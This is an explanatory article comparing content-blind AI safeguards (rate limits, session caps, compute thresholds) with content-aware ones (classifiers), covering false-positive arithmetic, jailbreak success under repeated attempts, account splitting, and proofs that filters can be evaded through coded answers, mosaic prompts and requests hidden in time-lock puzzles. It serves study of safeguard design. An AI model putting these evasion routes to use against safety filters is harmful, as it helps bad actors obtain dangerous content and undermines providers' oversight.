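# Content-Blind and Content-Aware Safeguards for AI Systems

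## The two kinds of safeguard and how each works

Safeguards for AI systems are rules and technical controls that prevent the systems from causing harm or make harm less likely. Developers, service providers and governments set them. Some depend on something a computer can count without reading any content, such as requests per minute, hours of use or the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Others depend on what a person or a model says or does, as when a filter blocks an answer about chemical weapons. Many services use both kinds together.

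ChatGPT for Teens is a version of OpenAI's chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes "quiet hours", when the chatbot is unavailable, and reminders to take a break. It also describes extra protections around self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and notifications to parents in some high-risk situations.

Suppose a parent has linked accounts with a sixteen-year-old and set quiet hours to begin at 11 p.m. At 11:40, the teenager wants help with an algebra problem but can't use ChatGPT. A message that hinted at suicide would be blocked too, because the rule depends only on the time and the account. At 4 p.m., quiet hours don't affect either message, but a different safeguard checks the content of both. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that software flags prompts that indicate a serious self-harm concern, and a small team of trained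 reviewers then looks for signs of acute distress. If they find any, the parent gets a notification. The same software checks the algebra question and doesn't flag it.

Quiet hours are a content-blind safeguard, meaning that a countable quantity such as time, volume, rate or compute triggers the rule, without any interpretation of what people say or make. The notifications are a content-aware safeguard, meaning that an interpretation of the text, image, code or action itself triggers the rule. A rough test is to imagine replacing every message with random characters of the same length, sent at the same moment from the same account. Quiet hours would still work, but the notifications would not. The replacement preserves only metadata, which is information about a message, account or job (its time, size, sender, frequency) rather than its content.

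The distinction is older than chatbots. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, drew it for messaging, e-mail and social media in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (2022). The paper was about end-to-end encryption, which prevents a provider from reading what its users send each other. Government officials had argued that providers cannot fight abuse if they cannot scan messages. Pfefferkorn answered that providers have plenty of other methods, and sorted the methods into two groups. "Content-dependent" techniques require the provider to be able to open users' files and messages at will. "Content-oblivious" techniques do not, and they include metadata analysis, caps on group size and limits on forwarding.

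Pfefferkorn's pair of terms and the newer pair classify user reports differently. When somebody reports an abusive message, the provider sees it, but Pfefferkorn still counts reporting as content-oblivious because the provider did not find the message through its own access. The definitions above classify a safeguard by what triggers it. They make a report content-aware because a person has read the message and judged it abusive, and that judgement starts the process. Access is an awkward basis for the distinction in AI services. A chatbot has to process the text of a prompt to answer it, so its provider could ordinarily look at anything.

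### Rate limits

A rate limit is the maximum number of requests or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that an account may use in a given period. A counter that resets every minute is the obvious way to enforce one, but it allows short bursts. If the limit is 60 requests per minute, a program can send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next, which is 120 requests in two seconds without breaking the limit.

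The token bucket method avoids this. Its "tokens" are permits, not word fragments. The bucket holds at most *b* permits (the burst size) and gains *r* permits per second (the refill rate) until it is full. Each request uses one permit, and a request fails if the bucket is empty.

With a refill rate *r* of one permit per second and a burst size *b* of ten, a program that has been idle starts with a full bucket of ten permits. If it sends 25 requests at once, ten succeed and fifteen return an error. Three seconds later it can send three more. If it then sends one request per second, it never hits the limit again. In any *T* seconds it can make at most *b* + *rT* successful requests, which is 70 in a minute and 3,610 in an hour. The burst size makes up much of this total over a few seconds but very little of it over a day.

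Anthropic's *Rate limits* documents such a system for businesses that call its Claude models from their own software. The stated purposes are to mitigate misuse and manage capacity. A limit of 60 requests per minute may in practice mean one request per second. For Claude Fable 5.2, the standard limits run from 4,000 to 13,000 requests per minute, depending on the customer's tier, with separate limits on input and output tokens. New customers may start with lower limits while they build up a history.

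Rate limits can be applied without knowing what requests are about, but they still require decisions about what to count. Anthropic doesn't count most input that it has already stored from an earlier request, so a customer with a limit of two million input tokens per minute can process ten million if 80 percent of its input is stored. Anthropic also sets a "ramp limit", under which a customer's use of a model in any minute may exceed its recent peak only by a fixed step. Requests in a sudden surge can therefore fail even when the customer is below the ordinary limit.

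### Session caps

A session cap limits continuous or daily use, measured in time or messages. In February 2023, Microsoft capped its new Bing chatbot at five turns per session and 50 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the service prompted the user to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. A user could still have 50 turns in a day by splitting them across ten sessions, but the model kept no memory from one session to the next.

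That suited the purpose, because Microsoft worried that very long chats confused the model. The company added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more.

Other caps limit how long a person can use a system. In October 2025, Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented personas, announced a limit of two hours per day for users under 18. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would lower the limit over the following weeks and end open-ended chat for these users by 25 November.

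A break reminder is a weak form of session cap because the user can ignore it and continue. The one in ChatGPT for Teens appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). To apply such a rule, the service would need to keep a running total of the minutes used in the previous three hours. A teenager who chats for 90 minutes straight gets the reminder, as does one who chats for 45 minutes, stops for 45 and then chats for another 45. But a teenager who chats for 25 minutes of every hour uses only 75 minutes in any three-hour period, and so could chat for a total of five hours over twelve hours without getting a reminder.

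The number of people a time rule reaches depends heavily on its threshold. According to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend under 15 minutes per day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours straight. A reminder set to appear after three unbroken hours would almost never appear. The 90-minute rule must reach at least as many teenagers, but the figures do not show how many more.

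### Compute thresholds

Rate limits and session caps apply to people who use a finished model, while a compute threshold applies earlier, to the developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. If it exceeds the threshold, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, legal duties apply to the model or its developer.

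For the usual kind of language model there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. Running the model forward takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. In models that send each token through only part of the network, only the parameters in that part count.

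Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations, which is above the European threshold. The developer could calculate this before buying any computer time.

The same number can also be calculated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, can perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The imaginary model would need about 190,000 chip-weeks, or 19,000 chips for ten weeks. Chips run well below their rated speed in real training, so the actual number of chip-weeks would be higher. An outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can use this method to check a developer's figure without learning how the model works.

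It is hard to decide which operations to count. After the main training run ("pre-training"), developers improve a model further by fine-tuning it on selected examples or on human feedback. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out, because the known statistical relations between compute and performance are based on pre-training alone and because other firms often repeat the fine-tuning many times. They add that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and took 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. The AI Act's recitals instead count both fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler's own figures partly support counting fine-tuning, since they report that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. Their argument that the amounts are small would also no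 longer hold if fine-tuning came to use much more compute relative to pre-training.

The formula doesn't depend on the content of the training text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens of gibberish would cross the threshold just as if it had been trained on chemistry journals. Compute is a measurable proxy for harm, since more compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then decide on precautions by testing what those models can do.

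### Classifiers

A classifier is a model that scores an input or output for harm, for example from 0 to 1, and triggers a block or a review if the score is above a threshold. It is often a language model trained on examples of permitted and forbidden text. The provider chooses the threshold and can adjust it without changing the classifier.

The following scores are invented, for a classifier that looks for help with chemical weapons.

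| Message | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a bread recipe | No | 0.01 |
| Nursing student's question about the symptoms of nerve agents | No | 0.55 |
| Request for instructions to make a nerve agent, disguised as a school exercise | Yes | 0.60 |
| Novelist's request for a scene in a poisoner's laboratory | No | 0.70 |
| The request for instructions, stated openly | Yes | 0.97 |

With the threshold at 0.9, the provider blocks the open request but lets the disguised one through. This is a false negative, harmful use that a safeguard lets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 is worse, because the disguised request still passes and the provider now refuses the novelist, which is a false positive. At 0.5 the provider stops both harmful requests but also refuses the nursing student. No setting gets all five right, because the novelist's request scores higher than the disguised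 one. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, and only a classifier with better scores can reduce both.

In a real service, the size of that trade-off depends on the base rate, the share of all use that is harmful before any safeguard acts. Where harmful messages are rare, even a low error rate on harmless ones can produce far more false alarms than true ones. A provider can limit the effects of false alarms by blocking only the messages with the highest scores and sending those with middling scores to human reviewers. OpenAI likewise has reviewers check self-harm alerts before a parent is notified.

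### Cases in between

Many safeguards fit neither definition cleanly. For example, OpenAI estimates which users are teenagers so that it can apply its teen protections, because users do not always give their real age. When it rolled out this method in January 2026, the signals it listed were all metadata: how long an account had existed, the times of day when its owner was active, patterns of use and the owner's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a later OpenAI help page, also mentions the general topics a user talks about. Both lists are open-ended, so the difference may reflect a change in the system or only in how OpenAI described it. Using topics involves some interpretation of what people write, though a much looser one than searching for signs of suicide.

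Character.AI similarly estimated users' ages from the type of character they chose to chat with and applied the two-hour limit to those it judged to be minors, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The limit itself depends only on time, but the decision about whom to limit is a guess based on users' tastes, so it also limits adults who have a teenager's tastes. A time limit for one age group can be only as content-blind as the method used to sort people by age.

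Checking for similarity between successive requests is another halfway case. A provider can convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compare the lists, and flag an account that sends thousands of near-identical questions. Software has to process the text to do this, and the rule wouldn't work on random characters, but no person or program judges whether the questions are harmful. The simplest version compares hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from files. Online services use them to find copies of known images of child abuse. Pfefferkorn treats hash matching as content-dependent but concedes that this is debatable, since a hash could equally be called metadata about the file.

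Metadata can also reveal content. Encryption hides the words that pass between a user and a chatbot, but someone watching the connection can still record the size and timing of each packet and train a classifier to guess the subject from the pattern. The classifier's output is an interpretation of the content, even though its input consists only of sizes and times.

Lawyers met this problem before AI developers did. American surveillance law long gave strong protection to what people said on the telephone and much weaker protection to the numbers they dialled. *It's Too Complicated* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2016) describes how this distinction broke down. When cheaper long-distance companies appeared, customers dialled a local number to reach the company, then an account code, then the number they wanted. To the local telephone company, the digits after the local number were now content,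 because the customer was communicating them to somebody else. On the internet, the same piece of data can switch status several times in transit, and the paper concludes that the legal distinction has become unworkable. Pfefferkorn gives a more everyday example, in which a picture in the body of a message is content but the same picture used as a profile image is metadata.

The title that a chatbot gives to a saved conversation is both information about the conversation and a summary of what the user said. It therefore makes more sense to place safeguards on a scale than to sort them into two groups. The scale runs from quiet hours, which need no interpretation before they take effect, to a weapons classifier, which needs a great deal.

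### Evasion, gaming, false positives and privacy

Four points of comparison matter most in choosing between the two kinds. Two of them, evasion and gaming, are easy to confuse.

Evasion means getting harmful use past a safeguard undetected. One example is the request for a nerve agent disguised as a school exercise, which is worded to produce a low score. Gaming means rearranging an activity so that its measured quantity stays within the limit while its substance is unchanged, and it need not involve any harm. For example, a company with 100,000 documents to summarise and a limit of 60 requests per minute would need about 28 hours. If it spread the work over ten accounts, it could produce the same summaries in under three hours without any account exceeding the limit.

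Account splitting, or spreading use across several accounts, is the standard way to get around any rule that counts per account. Providers can make it harder by applying limits to a larger unit. Anthropic enforces its limits on a whole organisation, so ten teams inside one company share a single allowance. That does not stop a person who registers ten organisations. Security researchers call the general problem, in which one person uses many false identities, a Sybil attack.

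A single act can both game a limit and disguise a forbidden use. If the owner of the ten accounts is collecting a model's answers to train a rival model, against the provider's terms, then splitting the work games the rate limit and also hides the forbidden use. The two problems still need different fixes, because the provider has to change what it counts or whom it counts it for to prevent gaming, but has to interpret the text better to catch a disguised request.

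A false positive is harmless use that a safeguard stops or flags. A classifier produces one when it misjudges meaning, as in the refusal to the novelist. A content-blind rule doesn't judge meaning, so it stops everyone who exceeds its limit, and if most heavy users are harmless, most of the people it stops will be harmless too. Stopping the teenager with the algebra problem at 11:40 is a false positive, even though the rule worked as the parent intended.

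Privacy depends on what a safeguard requires somebody to read, keep or pass on. The classifier starts at a disadvantage because it has to process the words themselves, but the provider can limit what happens next. OpenAI, for example, gives parents no access to their children's conversations, and its notifications include only what it considers necessary for the teenager's safety.

Counting also reduces privacy, because the provider must know whose use it is counting. To prevent account splitting, it must find out which accounts share an owner, and to apply a limit to teenagers, it must find out which users are teenagers. If ChatGPT classifies an adult as a teenager, the adult may have to verify their age to stop receiving break reminders. They can do this by sending a live selfie or a government identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie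 or document and that Persona deletes them within seven days.

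## What arithmetic and theory say about limits and filters

We can work out a good deal about both kinds of safeguard on paper before testing a real system. The analysis of classifiers starts with how rare harmful use is.

### How many flags are correct

Three numbers determine what share of a classifier's flags are correct. The base rate *b* is the share of all use that is harmful. The detection rate *d* is the share of harmful use that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless use that it flags. Out of *N* conversations, *bN* are harmful, and the classifier flags *dbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Divide the correct flags by all the flags and *N* cancels out:

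share of flags that are correct = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A hypothetical service has 10 million conversations per day, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95 percent of the harmful conversations and only 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. On an average day, it catches 9 or 10 harmful conversations and also flags about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 530 is correct, although the classifier judges 99.95 percent of all conversations correctly.

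Better detection would hardly help, because a classifier that caught all 10 would still raise 5,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would leave 500 false alarms, and about 2 percent of the flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could raise only about one false alarm per million harmless conversations.

Network security engineers met this problem long before chatbots. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small network that writes a million log records per day, of which 20 come from break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be correct. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system much more than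 missed break-ins do. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its signals are false, though nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

The effect of 5,000 false alarms depends on how the service responds to a flag. If the chatbot refuses to answer, it wrongly refuses one conversation in 2,000, which most users will rarely notice. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, the service needs about 21 full-time reviewers to find 9 or 10 harmful conversations per day. If the service closes the account, it could lock out 5,000 harmless users every day.

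A provider can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. A simple version for a chatbot would act only on an account's second flag. With the invented classifier, a harmless user who has 100 conversations in a month has about a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag, but about a 0.12 percent chance of two or more.

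That calculation assumes that errors occur at random. In practice, a novelist who keeps returning to a scene in a poisoner's laboratory would be flagged repeatedly, while a person who needs only one harmful answer may get it before the second flag.

### Repeated attempts

Someone whose request fails can try again. Suppose that each try gets past the safeguard with probability *p*, and that the tries are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

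1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each try independently has a small chance *p* of getting past a filter, a person has an even chance of getting through at least once after about 0.7/*p* tries. For a filter that stops 99.9 percent of harmful requests, that is about 700 tries.

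Real tries are rarely independent, and this can greatly change the result. Suppose that tries at a large set of forbidden requests succeed 1 percent of the time on average. If every request has an independent 1 percent chance on each try, 100 tries at one request have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But if one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do, retrying a failed request never helps.

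Measurements fall between these extremes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks on the AI models of the time succeeded more often as the number of attempts rose. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed each of the 159 harmful requests in the same data separately. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests had such a small chance of success per attempt that they kept failing for a very long time.

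*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a starker split, in which some forbidden behaviours appeared on almost every try and many others only rarely. The exact shape of the averaged curve is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rejects the simple power law that earlier work fitted to it.

To predict how likely repeated attempts are to succeed, a provider needs to know both the average success rate and how the rate varies from one request to another. The formula for independent attempts doesn't give an upper limit, because a person who learns from each refusal raises *p* along the way and will then succeed sooner than the table indicates.

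### What a rate limit buys

A rate limit reduces the number of tries per day but does not change *p*, the chance that each try succeeds. If *p* is 0.1 percent, a person needs 693 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once. That takes less than 12 minutes at one try per second and two weeks at 50 tries per day. The chance of eventual success still approaches certainty for anyone who keeps trying.

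A two-week delay can be useful because it gives the provider time to notice the pattern and repair the weakness, and makes the attempt more expensive for anyone who pays for labour or computing. A limit designed for business customers gives much less protection. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Fable 5.2 is 4,000 requests per minute, which would allow 693 tries in about ten seconds.

Passwords show what a limit can achieve in better conditions. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires services to limit failed login attempts on each account, which keeps *n* small. Services must also keep *p* small by rejecting any new password that appears on a list of common or leaked ones. The list should be long enough to exclude the passwords an attacker would probably guess before reaching the limit, but according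 to NIST, making it much longer brings little benefit.

Ten guesses at a random four-digit code have a 0.1 percent chance of success, while unlimited guesses are certain to succeed. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that a password needs to be considerably longer if an attacker can guess without limit, for example after stealing a service's password file.

A chatbot provider can copy only part of this. The login rule barely affects honest users because it counts failures. To count failures, the provider needs a classifier to decide which requests to refuse, and the classifier's mistakes will carry over into the count. An attacker can also return the count to zero by opening a new account, since a forbidden answer can be obtained through any account, while a password thief has to get into a particular one.

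### Account splitting

With *k* accounts, a person can make *k* times as many requests without exceeding the limit on any of them. The maximum number of requests a token bucket allows in *T* seconds rises from *b* + *rT* to *k*(*b* + *rT*), where *b* is now the burst size and *r* the refill rate. If each account allows *n* tries, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏⁿ.

The price of an account then matters as much as the limit. Suppose a provider closes an account after *L* refused requests, and opening another costs *c*. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average, which takes about 1/(*pL*) accounts and costs about *c*/(*pL*). With a 0.1 percent chance of success per try, 20 refusals per account and a price of $5 per account, the attacker needs about 50 accounts, at a total cost of about $250.

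Making the classifier ten times harder to get past would raise the cost to $2,500. Charging $50 per account would have the same effect, as would closing accounts after two refusals, though that rule would also catch many more harmless people. The effects multiply, so combining any two of these changes would raise the cost to $25,000. This is a strong reason to use content-blind and content-aware safeguards together, at least against an attacker with a limited budget.

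A harder question is whether a provider can stop one person from opening many accounts. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gives the classic answer. It considers networks of computers that know each other only through messages. Each honest computer presents one identity, but a dishonest one may present several. To check whether two identities are different computers, a member of the network can ask a trusted authority, run a test, or take the word of other members.

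The test would have to be something that one computer cannot do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ρ different members. The weakest honest member must be able to pass the test, so a computer a hundred times as powerful can pass it a hundred times. The network also has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to pass one test after another and create an unlimited number of false identities.

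Vouching fails in a similar way. Suppose a network admits any newcomer that *q* existing members vouch for. Once attackers control *q* identities, they can vouch for as many false ones as they like. Douceur concluded that without a central authority on identity, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordinated testing.

The networks Douceur studied had nobody in charge, but a chatbot provider controls its own accounts. It can ask for a phone number, a payment card or a passport, relying on a phone company, a bank or a government to know who is who. People can hold several phone numbers and cards, so these checks make extra accounts harder to get but don't rule them out. Douceur also warned that a system that implicitly depends on someone else's identity scheme can lose its protection when that scheme changes for unrelated reasons.

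*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity and cancels stolen ones. In practice, this requires a manual or in-person check. A provider that asks only for an e-mail address therefore has to assume determined users will get around a per-person limit.

### Whom a volume cap stops

Even if everyone had one account, a volume cap would limit some kinds of harm much more than others. The following figures describe an invented service with a million accounts.

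| Accounts | Typical use | Messages per account per day | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | Occasional questions | 10 | No |
| 95,000 | Regular office work | 100 | No |
| 4,900 | Programming, translation, research | 1,000 | No |
| 90 | Mass production of scam messages | 2,000 | Yes |
| 10 | One dangerous question among ordinary ones | 10 | Yes |

A cap of 500 messages per day affects 4,990 accounts. It cuts the scammers' output by three-quarters, from 180,000 messages to 45,000. But 98 percent of the affected accounts are harmless, and together they lose about 2.5 million messages per day. The cap doesn't block any of the ten dangerous questions.

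Raising the cap to 1,500 avoids interrupting any harmless users and still cuts the scammers' output by a quarter. Each scammer can recover the loss by opening a second account and sending 1,000 messages per day from each. Their accounts would then be indistinguishable by volume from those of the programmers and translators. Lowering the cap to 50 would interrupt 95,000 office workers as well, and the dangerous questions would still get through, because only a cap of zero would stop them.

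A cap is therefore most useful against harm that needs volume, such as spam and distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which usually takes a large number of answers. When a single answer can do the damage, a cap helps only if the person needs many attempts to get it.

Whether a cap can stop bulk abuse without hurting honest users depends on how much abusers' volume exceeds theirs. One proposal for reducing e-mail spam, for example, was a content-blind safeguard that would have required every sender to solve a small computing puzzle for each message. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate e-mails per day, not counting mailing lists. They calculated that to make spam unprofitable, each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds, which would limit a machine to 2,000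 messages per day.

That left plenty of room for honest senders, but Laurie and Clayton then accounted for the fact that spammers often hijack other people's computers and pay nothing for the computing. If spammers controlled a million machines, keeping spam down to 1 percent of e-mail would require a limit of 250 messages per machine per day, or nearly six minutes of computing per message. That is only about four times what the average honest sender sends, and many honest senders are well above average. Using the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that puzzles hard enough to deter spammers would prevent significant numbers of legitimate senders from sending e-mail as they had before.

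Some of their inputs, such as the number of hijacked computers, were close to guesses. But their conclusion depends mostly on how much heavy honest use overlaps with abuse, which an AI provider can check in its own records before choosing a cap.

### Limits proved for filters

A filter that reads content can stop a single harmful message, which no useful volume cap can do. Several groups of researchers have proved that such a filter cannot be perfect. Their proofs rest on different assumptions, some of which are far from everyday use.

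*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with requests for computer programs. A provider may want to block any program that would do something harmful when run. The paper's argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

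The proof uses a program that runs a computation and then, if the computation finishes, does something harmful. Such a program can be written for any computation, and it is harmful exactly when the computation finishes. A filter that could judge every such program correctly could therefore also determine whether any given computation finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved no algorithm can do.

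The theorem assumes unlimited program length and unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, where both are limited, but they cite decades of virus detection as evidence that judging programs is also hard in practice.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any string of text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings break the policy. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that behave harmfully or a ban on false statements of arithmetic. When no algorithm can decide, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

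A computer can always tell whether an account has exceeded its limit on requests per minute. The difficulty for content-blind safeguards is that the number of requests does not directly measure harm. A provider can enforce a cap of 500 messages perfectly and still stop people who are doing no harm.

Actions can also be easier to control than text. Amer and colleagues show that software that can see and block every action a running program takes can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions. For an AI agent, the ban might cover deleting files or sending payments. This works only if the list of banned actions covers the harm. If the harm lies in what the agent writes in an ordinary file, somebody still has to judge the text.

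#### Coded answers and harmless parts

If answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible strings, so a filter could in principle hold a complete list of the forbidden ones. Amer and colleagues prove that no general method can produce the right filter for every length when the policy is undecidable, but this doesn't rule out a perfect filter at any particular length.

Glukhov and colleagues prove an impossibility result for filtering answers of limited length. They assume that a model can rewrite its answers in any code the user specifies, and that the filter has access only to the answer, not to the code. A forbidden text remains forbidden in coded form if the user can decode it. But any permitted text could be the coded form of some forbidden text, so the filter has to allow everything or block everything.

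This is consistent with Amer and colleagues' result because the two papers define "forbidden" differently. Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of strings, while for Glukhov and colleagues it depends on what the reader can decode. The second definition is closer to what a provider cares about, but Glukhov and colleagues' theorem assumes a filter with very little information. A filter that also receives the user's request may have access to the instructions for the code, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result wouldn't apply to it.

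Their last argument, which matters most for the design of real services, is that harmless parts can make up a harmful whole. For example, a malicious program may be built from functions that each have ordinary uses, and a user could ask for each function in a separate conversation. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would have no grounds for blocking any of these requests, which Glukhov and colleagues call "mosaic prompts".

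The user has to know which parts to request and how to put them together. In the extreme case, a model that prints single letters has supplied every part of every forbidden text, but the user has learned nothing new. The danger is greatest where the parts are hard to make and easy to assemble. To detect such requests, the provider has to compare many conversations from the same user, which means keeping them for longer. A user can also spread the parts among several accounts, so account splitting can weaken a content-aware safeguard as well as a rate limit.

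#### Filters that are weaker than the model

Cryptographers have found another limit, which arises when a filter has less computing power than the model it protects. Providers usually make the filter much smaller than the model because a large one would be expensive and slow. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots have.

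*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, sets out the argument. It assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings, that harmless prompts are varied, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle seals a message so that anybody can open it, but only after a set amount of computing. In the best-known design, the solver has to square a number repeatedly. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't make it faster.

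Ball and colleagues prove that under these assumptions there are models that no such filter can protect. In outline, an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. Until it is solved, the puzzle looks like random data, so the filter can't detect it. The filter must either let the harmful prompt through or block harmless prompts that look the same.

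This result would not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. But that filter would cost about as much as the model, and someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

For filters that check answers, Ball and colleagues prove a limit that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof also assumes that neither the model nor the filter can work out how harmful an answer is. Their example is an AI that writes a complex cost-cutting business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The limit does not apply where a filter can easily recognise harm, so it concerns subtle long-term damage much more than plain instructions for a weapon.

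### From the worst case to ordinary use

These proofs show that failures exist, but not that they are common or that anyone can find them. Amer and colleagues note that their own theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. They show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks all forbidden outputs and blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes, although there may be no practical way to find it.

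The result on weaker filters has a similar gap, since it proves that vulnerable models exist but not that every model is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles, opens them and follows the instructions inside, and they concede that its behaviour may seem contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went further than the theorem when it presented the work as proof that any system with fewer resources for safety than for capability will remain vulnerable.

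Ball and colleagues reply that a regulator or outside company imposing a filter may know nothing about the model's internal workings. The filter then has to work for any model, and one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They also cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, through a weakness that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. The argument about regulators is stronger, because the theft shows that a contrived flaw can become a real one but is weak evidence of how likely that is here.

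Amer and colleagues reply with an argument that doesn't need a contrived model. Average error is measured over ordinary use, but attackers deliberately look for the exceptions. Let α be the share of use that comes from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ, however low the average error is.

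In the invented service with 10 million conversations per day, α is one in a million. If σ is 5 percent, the filter misses one harmful conversation in every 20 million conversations, or one every two days. The provider can probably accept that if each one helps somebody write a mediocre scam, but not if each one could help somebody build a weapon that kills thousands of people. No theorem gives σ for a real filter, so someone has to measure it by attacking the filter.

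In May 2026, the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a related proof in a security journal. An earlier version, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, to the rules that govern an AI system. According to NIST's June 2026 news release, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof does not give attackers a method for finding the prompts that work.

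Vassilev advises continually searching for weaknesses, repairing them, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, with the aim of making new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Amer and colleagues think the rules should also allow for some failures. Where a policy depends on meaning or effect, they would set a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker, rather than demand that a system never produce something.

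## Red-team tests of content classifiers

Red-teaming means paying or organising people to try to break a safeguard to measure its strength. Anthropic has published results from several rounds of red-teaming its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company counted the attacks that got through and measured the share of ordinary traffic that the filters refused.

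Most of the attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past safeguards on most forbidden questions in a field. Building a weapon takes answers to many questions, so a trick that works on only one of them is much less useful.

### From a written list to a filter

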